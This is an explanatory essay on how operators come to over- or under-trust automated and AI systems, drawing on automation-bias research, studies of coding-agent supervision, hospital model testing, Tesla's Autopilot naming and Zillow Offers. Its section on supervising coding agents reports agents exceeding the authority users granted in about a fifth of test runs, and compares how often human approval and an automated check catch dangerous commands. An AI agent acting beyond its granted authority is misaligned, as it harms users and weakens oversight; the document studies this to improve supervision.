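Few operators read a system card or a validation study. Most judge a system by using it, and they usually begin with easy cases because mistakes there do little harm. When the system does well, they infer that it will also do well on harder or different cases and start giving it those. They check its work less, because they have found so few problems. That makes them less likely to notice errors on the new cases, so they stay confident. Yue's weeks with a toy inbox were the start of such a process.

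This experience can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, an operator checks all of the first 100 outputs, which are easy, and finds 2 errors. The operator then moves on to cases where the system gets 10 in every 100 wrong, but checks only one output in ten. On average, the operator now finds one error per 100 outputs, half as many as before, even though the system is wrong five times as often. Counting errors per check would eventually reveal the change, but ten checks have about a 35% chance of finding no errors.

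### Appropriate trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how much people should trust a machine. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for its operator to understand fully, because the operator then decides whether to rely on it based on trust rather than full understanding.

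Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit a system well or badly, including calibration and resolution. Calibration means that a person's trust matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it is almost the same for a system that is right 70% of the time as for one that is right 99% of the time.

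Specificity is the quality of trust most relevant to untested conditions. A person with specific trust distinguishes between a system's parts or functions, and between situations. Someone who thinks "the agent follows my instructions in short sessions," rather than just "the agent is good at email," has reason to doubt how it will behave in long sessions.

People may trust a system because of its past performance, how it works, or what its designers built it for. An operator who knows only the past performance cannot tell which changes in conditions matter. One who also knows that an agent summarises long conversations can see why its results on a small inbox may not hold for a larger one. Lee and See advise designers to show operators how a system works and what it is for, along with its record, and to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

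### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people check automated systems. Complacency is poor monitoring of such a system, seen when an operator misses failures that an attentive person would have caught. Automation bias affects the operator's decisions. An operator makes an omission error by failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error by following wrong advice despite other information that contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to people directing their attention away from whatever seems to be working.

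People become complacent about automation mainly when they have several things to do at once. In experiments, people who only had to watch the automation usually caught its failures, while people who also had manual tasks missed many of them. Operators also caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. A system that works well for weeks therefore makes its operators more likely to miss its next failure.

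Automation bias also grows with a system's reliability, and it is stronger when the system recommends a decision than when it only supplies information. Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias in some experiments, but working in pairs did not. Experts were susceptible to both complacency and automation bias.

People who supervise several AI agents are in much the same position as the busy participants in those experiments. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study Anthropic published of its own staff. By August 2026, the agents that employees started were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the week. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

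### How people generalise from one success to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people use observed cases to predict new ones. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

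For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough for a fairly small language model to predict. The predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people learn more from seeing errors than from seeing correct answers. When an AI system got an easy question wrong, people also expected it to do worse on hard ones, as they would with a person.

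Language models often break these patterns. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Users' beliefs about a system help determine which tasks they give it, so a better model can do worse in use, as Vafa and colleagues show. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly limit the first to arithmetic but conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the user asks the second model equal numbers of each kind, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first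 gets none of its arithmetic questions wrong.

The researchers then compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. When a missed opportunity and a mistake counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, though the others scored only slightly higher, from 0.381 to 0.392. These models are now old, and people who use a model for months see more than one answer. The experiment still shows why greater ability alone does not solve the problem. People have more reasons to expect a capable model to succeed in the cases where it fails.

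Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested the consequences in a workplace experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. One set of tasks, which involved inventing and marketing a new product, suited the model. Consultants with AI finished 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

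Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's abilities. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interviews. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. Yet the AI users' recommendations were better written, even when they were wrong. Both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work, and nothing on the screen marked the second one as unsuitable for the model.

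AI agents' competence is still uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher who had seen an agent monitor training runs well would have had little reason from that experience to expect it to fail at three out of four of these coding tasks.

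The agents are also improving quickly. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. An operator who gave up on an agent in March may therefore underestimate it in October.

### Fluent answers and emergency signs

When people cannot check an answer, they look for other signs that it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model's own explanation works as such a sign. In their main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they extracted from internal probabilities that participants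 could not see.

On multiple-choice questions, participants overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, they rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one only 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model's internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% of the time. Results for two other models were similar. So the models contained useful information about their own errors that their text did not convey to readers.

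Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them better at spotting errors. The overconfidence may be larger here than in daily use, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only about half of the multiple-choice ones correctly. People used to better results would overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions. The same happens to an operator who moves from easy cases to hard ones.

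Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that even a recent, visible failure may not reduce trust. A robot led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, taking half of them on a detour through the wrong room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, labelled as an emergency guide, pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 people followed it, including the 13 it had just led into the wrong room.

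In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger, which would make following the robot more reasonable than it looks. But when participants had the least time to think, trust in the robot's purpose, in Lee and See's terms, seems to have outweighed evidence about its performance.

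### Trials with physicians and data analysts

Recent trials with language models have found that professional training does not prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received normal advice from ChatGPT-4o. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and were free to ignore it.

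Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% with the normal advice and 73% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Automation bias explains only part of this difference, because the physicians with flawed advice were misled in some cases but also went without the correct advice that helped their colleagues. A group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

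*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic that asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate a farm advice programme with the help of an AI coding agent. The specialists had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, and either option was defensible each time. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know about the coin flips.

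Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

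These specialists were not wrong to follow the agent, since both options were reasonable, and they may have found its arguments persuasive. But readers of their reports would have little chance of knowing how much the agent had decided. If the agent had favoured a poor method for this kind of data, the specialist's signature would have been weak evidence that a person had considered the method independently. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the trial was small and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

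### How users supervise coding agents

People's habits of supervising a system develop over months, while laboratory experiments last about an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked by default for permission before running each command or changing a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%.

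Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does between a user's messages. Over three months, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", and the rise in interruptions supports a favourable reading of this trust. Experienced users may have learned that approving every step wastes attention, so they let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, which they are also better at recognising. In programming this is often sensible, since version control lets people undo most changes to code.

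Users may instead have become complacent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users give the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. Some of the extra interruptions would appear even if users paid no more attention than before, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while a user who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. The figures also compare newcomers with people who kept using the product, who may have trusted it more from the start.

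Deciding between the two readings requires knowing what share of harmful actions users catch under each arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which they stop looking closely. But an approval rate does not measure the share of harmful actions caught. If only one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of all commands.

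Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, the result suggests that most users who stop approving each step lose much less protection than they might think, because step-by-step approval was catching few dangerous commands.

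This makes the move away from approval look more reasonable, but it does not show that interruption works better. An agent is harder to stop in time when it is deleting mail or changing a live database than when it is editing code. Users also have many unauthorized actions to watch for. In tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

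Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026). Future data on automatic approval will therefore be a weaker measure of users' trust, because many people keep the default. Anthropic had earlier reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and had advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

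### When people reject good systems

People also trust systems too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This fits the finding of Vafa and colleagues that wrong answers change beliefs more than right ones. Excessive trust may therefore depend heavily on people not seeing a system's errors.

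Distrust can also last longer than it should. Lee and See note that people mostly learn how well automation performs by using it, so someone who stops using a system after an early failure will not see it improve.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in experiments that radiologists performed no better on average when they were shown an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, although both were often based on the same image. The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to have them work on it together.

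Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians with access may have rejected its correct suggestions, and others may not have known how to use it well.

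Radiologists can also make the opposite error and follow AI advice that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A profession can therefore underuse good advice on average and still follow bad advice in many cases. Simply telling people to trust AI more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

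Relying on a system often improves results when the system suits the task. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that in the Anthropic trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. A specialist who refused the agent's help to stay independent would probably have produced a worse analysis.

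### The effects of training, displayed uncertainty and forced checks

General training in how to use AI has a poor record. In the consulting experiment, about 60% of those who received the introduction to GPT-4 got the unsuitable task right, compared with 70% of those who only got the model. The introduction may have made them more confident without showing them where the model would fail. The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the training.

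Letting operators experience an aid's failures works better than only warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but still not everything they needed to. The study was small, and people learn mainly about the kind of failure they experience in training.

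Showing people a model's uncertainty improves their estimates of its accuracy more than it improves their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues wrote explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then analysed the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy became considerably better, as did their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

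A warning of this kind is therefore most useful to someone who has an alternative, such as enough expertise to solve the problem or a colleague to pass it to. It also helps only if the model's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, which is least certain in unfamiliar conditions. Explanations without a statement of uncertainty can do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

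Forced checks vary in how much thought they require. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. A permission prompt requires much less thought, and the 13.6% detection rate suggests that requiring a click can achieve little.

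Making a decision before consulting a persuasive agent only partly protects people from its influence. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both options. An organisation can test either idea on its own staff by planting known errors among the agent's outputs and counting how many the staff catch. Airport security uses a similar test, adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans, which also gives screeners regular practice at spotting rare threats.

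## Why organisations deploy without evidence for their own conditions

An organisation can check a system more thoroughly than a single user. It can employ statisticians, run a trial before buying, and compare its own records with the system's output. Many organisations do little of this, even when their staff are careful. Another company holds some of the facts they need, and checking has a visible cost but usually no visible benefit.

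### What developers disclose

Developers and deployers each lack facts that the other has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes this gap for HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting where its customers will run these agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

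The index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For each agent, the researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. Tests of a model alone can miss failures caused by the software around it, such as the compaction feature that apparently removed Yue's instruction.

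The gaps were largest in products for businesses, where 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. The index includes only public information and what developers sent the researchers, so a large customer may see more under a confidentiality agreement, though a small one has less power to ask for it.

Developers often said little about their models' limits even before AI agents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the short documents that describe AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, as they stood in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section, but 89% of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model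 is not meant for production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but deployers cannot learn from them where performance drops.

Model cards take little time to write. In one study, a researcher wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. Finding a model's limits takes more work because someone has to run extra tests. The results may also put customers off.

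### Local testing in US hospitals

A deployer can make up for missing information by testing the system on its own data, but this is much harder for a small organisation. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that a model catches, to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 100 patients with sepsis. If 4% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year will see that many in under three weeks, while one with 1,000 will need two and a half years. Someone also has to review the records to decide which patients actually had sepsis.

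The benefit of local testing is hard to see whatever the result. If the model passes, the hospital has spent money and changed nothing. If the model fails and the hospital rejects it, the harm avoided does not show up in any statistics.

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US acute-care hospitals to measure how many run such tests. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of those hospitals had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

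Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had developed their own models. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit local patients. These hospitals may therefore be the least able to test a model, even though they have the most reason to.

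The 2024 round of the survey shows progress at only some hospitals. ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department, published the results in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The table shows what share of the hospitals using predictive AI had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
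| All | 63% | 71% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Customers of the leading health-record vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% |

Nong's 61% probably also refers to all or most models, since it is close to the 2024 figure of 63%. In 2024, 82% of hospitals had checked at least a few models and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that had checked none. For bias, 74% had checked at least a few models and 21% did not know. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so it seems more common for hospitals not to know whether anyone had tested their models than to know that nobody had.

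These figures may also overstate local testing. The question covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if another hospital in its group had run the test on quite different patients. It did not cover what the tests showed or whether anyone acted on them.

Organisations deploy without this evidence partly because they lack money. In a 2025 survey of finance chiefs at health systems, only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. The share with some process for governing AI had risen from 41% to 70% in a year, so many organisations now have a process but may not have the staff to test the tools they approve.

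### Late errors and quiet periods

An organisation that does not test a system under its own conditions cannot rely on learning from mistakes after deployment, because it discovers many of them late or never. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A benefits office that investigates only the claims a system flags cannot count the fraud the system missed. If a doctor treats a patient after an alarm and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been false or the treatment may have worked. The weakness of the original Epic Sepsis Model became widely known only when outside researchers compared its scores with patients' records.

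When no errors are visible, managers can easily treat each quiet period as proof of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described an extreme case in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**. NASA then launched Challenger on a colder morning than any previous launch. The cold made the seals less flexible, and the earlier flights were evidence only about warmer weather.

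The same can happen with an AI system. A company may require staff to review every output, then let them skip the review in a busy week. If nothing goes wrong, skipping it becomes the usual practice, and relaxing the rules further seems like a small change.

A period without failures is evidence that a system is safe, but often weaker evidence than it seems. A system with a 2% chance of a serious failure each month has a 78% chance of getting through a year without one. If a manager initially thinks a system is equally likely to be this risky or perfectly safe, a year without a serious failure should raise the manager's probability that it is safe from 50% to only 56%. This assumes that staff would have noticed a failure, and the quiet year is little evidence about a second year in different conditions.

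### Product names and the domain users assume

A product's name can make people assume that it works in more conditions than its manual permits. Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about the names of Autopilot and four similar systems. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random (*What's in a name?*, 2020).

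*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of people asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the others. The interviewers did not name the brand or describe the system. Tesla's manual described the steering function as a hands-on feature.

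Because the interviewers assigned the names at random, the names probably caused the difference. The survey does not show how owners behave after months with the car and its warnings. The answers for the other names suggest that many drivers would misunderstand such systems whatever manufacturers called them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that Tesla's use of the terms was misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using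 ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026).

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it avoided any suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla has also sued to overturn the finding, which it says unfairly portrays the company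 as a fraud (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

In October 2026 Tesla began calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla is seeking approval for the system in several European countries. US drivers typically pay $99 a month for it, which gives Tesla a commercial reason to keep an ambitious name wherever regulators allow it.

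Buyers may find it hard to act together against such claims. In the same month, a US appeals court ruled that California customers could not sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims, because they could not show that all of them had seen the allegedly false statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

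### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow developed and used its own pricing model, so a gap between developer and deployer cannot explain what went wrong. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. The plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested this on historical data and in simulations, and it aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home, on average.

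Then the pandemic briefly froze sales, and prices later rose at an unprecedented rate. On an earnings call in November 2021, chief executive Rich Barton said that Zillow had gained an average of 5.76% per home in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). By then the market was cooling, and Zillow had bought too many homes over the summer at prices that were too high, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Zillow to Shutter iBuyer Business*. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

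Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. Its homes division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow closed Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its staff.

The model contributed to the failure through its forecasts, which were wrong in both directions by more than Zillow had thought possible. Managers decided how much money to stake on those forecasts. They adopted a plan that would work only if errors were small, then expanded quickly in a market unlike the one in their data. Finance chief Allen Parker said the company had overestimated how fast it could scale up its operations. Renovations and sales were delayed, which left Zillow exposed to price changes for longer.

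The second-quarter profit was almost three times the upper limit of the target range. It could have served as a warning, because a profit that far above target was as much a sign of inaccurate forecasts as a loss of that size would have been. It is unclear how managers interpreted it at the time, and the published explanation comes from executives who had reason to stress the market's unpredictability. Barton conceded that it would be naive to expect no more shocks.

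### The cost of waiting

Waiting for local evidence also does harm if the system works. A company that spent a year testing an agent as useful as Microsoft's phishing assistant would miss threats during that year. For the hospital with 1,000 admissions, a rule that required 100 local sepsis cases before any use would be close to a ban, because the developer might replace the model before the hospital finished the test. Small hospitals already have less access to predictive AI. In the 2024 survey, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used it, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Several small hospitals could pool their cases, although a good average result might hide a poor one at a single site.

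Some local conditions also become visible only once the system is in use. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy by running it without showing anyone its scores, but it cannot learn this way whether nurses will respond to the alarms or start to ignore them.

This is a good argument for starting small, so that an organisation can find errors while they are few and correctable. It does not justify expanding before the results are in. Zillow could have compared its forecasts with actual sale prices without buying any homes. It did have to buy some to learn how long renovations took, or whether owners mostly accepted the offers that were too high, but far fewer than the 9,680 it bought in three months.

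## How the permitted conditions of use are written down

An organisation that wants to start with limited use has to write down the conditions in which its staff may use the system. Otherwise nobody will notice when use spreads beyond those conditions. Automated driving has the most developed method for this, while medical regulators use a much shorter statement. Neither is easy to apply to general-purpose language models.

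### Operational design domains

An **operational design domain** (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may include limits on place, weather and time of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. This is the usual definition, and it comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, quotes the 2021 version in a concept paper for its own ODD format, OpenODD.

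Each driving feature has its own ODD, which may exclude conditions that a person would find easy. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the version of J3016 shared by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the example of a feature that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. A person has to take over when the traffic clears.

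To write an ODD, engineers choose attributes such as rainfall, give each one a permitted range, rule out dangerous combinations, and name the signal used to measure each attribute. ISO (2023) standardised the attributes for cars in ISO 34503 and grouped them under three headings. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

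The ranges have to be precise enough to determine whether any situation is inside or outside the permitted conditions. "No heavy rain" is too vague and should be replaced with a figure, such as a limit of 5 mm per hour. Combinations of conditions also matter, because two conditions may be safe separately but dangerous together. In one of ASAM's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but no faster than 40 km/h in heavy fog.

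The author also has to decide how to treat conditions the list leaves out. A restrictive ODD excludes anything unlisted, while a permissive ODD includes it. ASAM leans towards using the restrictive mode in general, with exceptions for individual statements.

Engineers increasingly write ODDs in a form that software can check, and ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD for this purpose. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO attributes into a template. The template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and uses 2.7 if the person writing the ODD gives no value. It has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so they must specify it. Skoglund and colleagues prefer explicit values for anything critical to safety because defaults, though they save work, can put a limit into the ODD that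 nobody considered.

A written operational design domain (ODD) lets a city or a customer check whether a vehicle suits the place where it will drive. ASAM gives the example of a city that expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle can handle only medium traffic, and its ODD excludes cyclists, fog and snow, so it may not drive itself there. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions in which people expect a vehicle to operate, which is a forecast of the actual domain.

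The operational design domain (ODD) records the conditions the developer designed the vehicle for, which are usually also the conditions in which it may be used. The ODD is not evidence that the vehicle performs well in those conditions, and ISO 34503 does not cover the basic test procedures that would provide such evidence. Guidance from the University of York requires developers to demonstrate safe operation within the defined conditions, and suggests restricting those conditions further if they cannot.

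### A worked example: a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to deliver groceries with a small robot that travels on pavements. Its engineers might write the following restrictive ODD, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Permitted range | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped pavements and crossings in one district | Satellite position matched to the map |
| Slope | Up to 8% | Tilt sensor |
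| Pavement width | At least 1.5 m | Laser scanner |
| Rain | Up to 4 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Air temperature | 2 to 35 °C | Thermometer on the robot |
| Light | At least 10 lux | Light sensor |
| People within 5 m | Up to 6 | Camera count |
| Robot's speed | Up to 6 km/h | Wheel sensors |

The engineers add two forbidden combinations. The robot may not operate in rain above 1 mm per hour on a slope above 5%, or in light below 50 lux with more than three people nearby. If it reaches a 6% slope in rain of 2 mm per hour, it is within every limit in the table but has to stop because the first combination is forbidden.

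Even this short list allows more situations than the company is likely to test. If a tester divides each of the eight ranges into three parts, there are 6,561 combinations, minus the forbidden ones. A few hundred test runs would leave most of them untested. The permitted domain would then be wider than the validated one, even though every limit is precise.

The list also misses some dangers. On a clear winter morning, the air is 3 °C and it isn't raining, but a shaded stretch of pavement has lost heat overnight and frozen. Every check passes, but the robot slips on the ice and slides off the kerb. The engineers listed air temperature because it is easy to measure, but the robot's safety here depends on grip.

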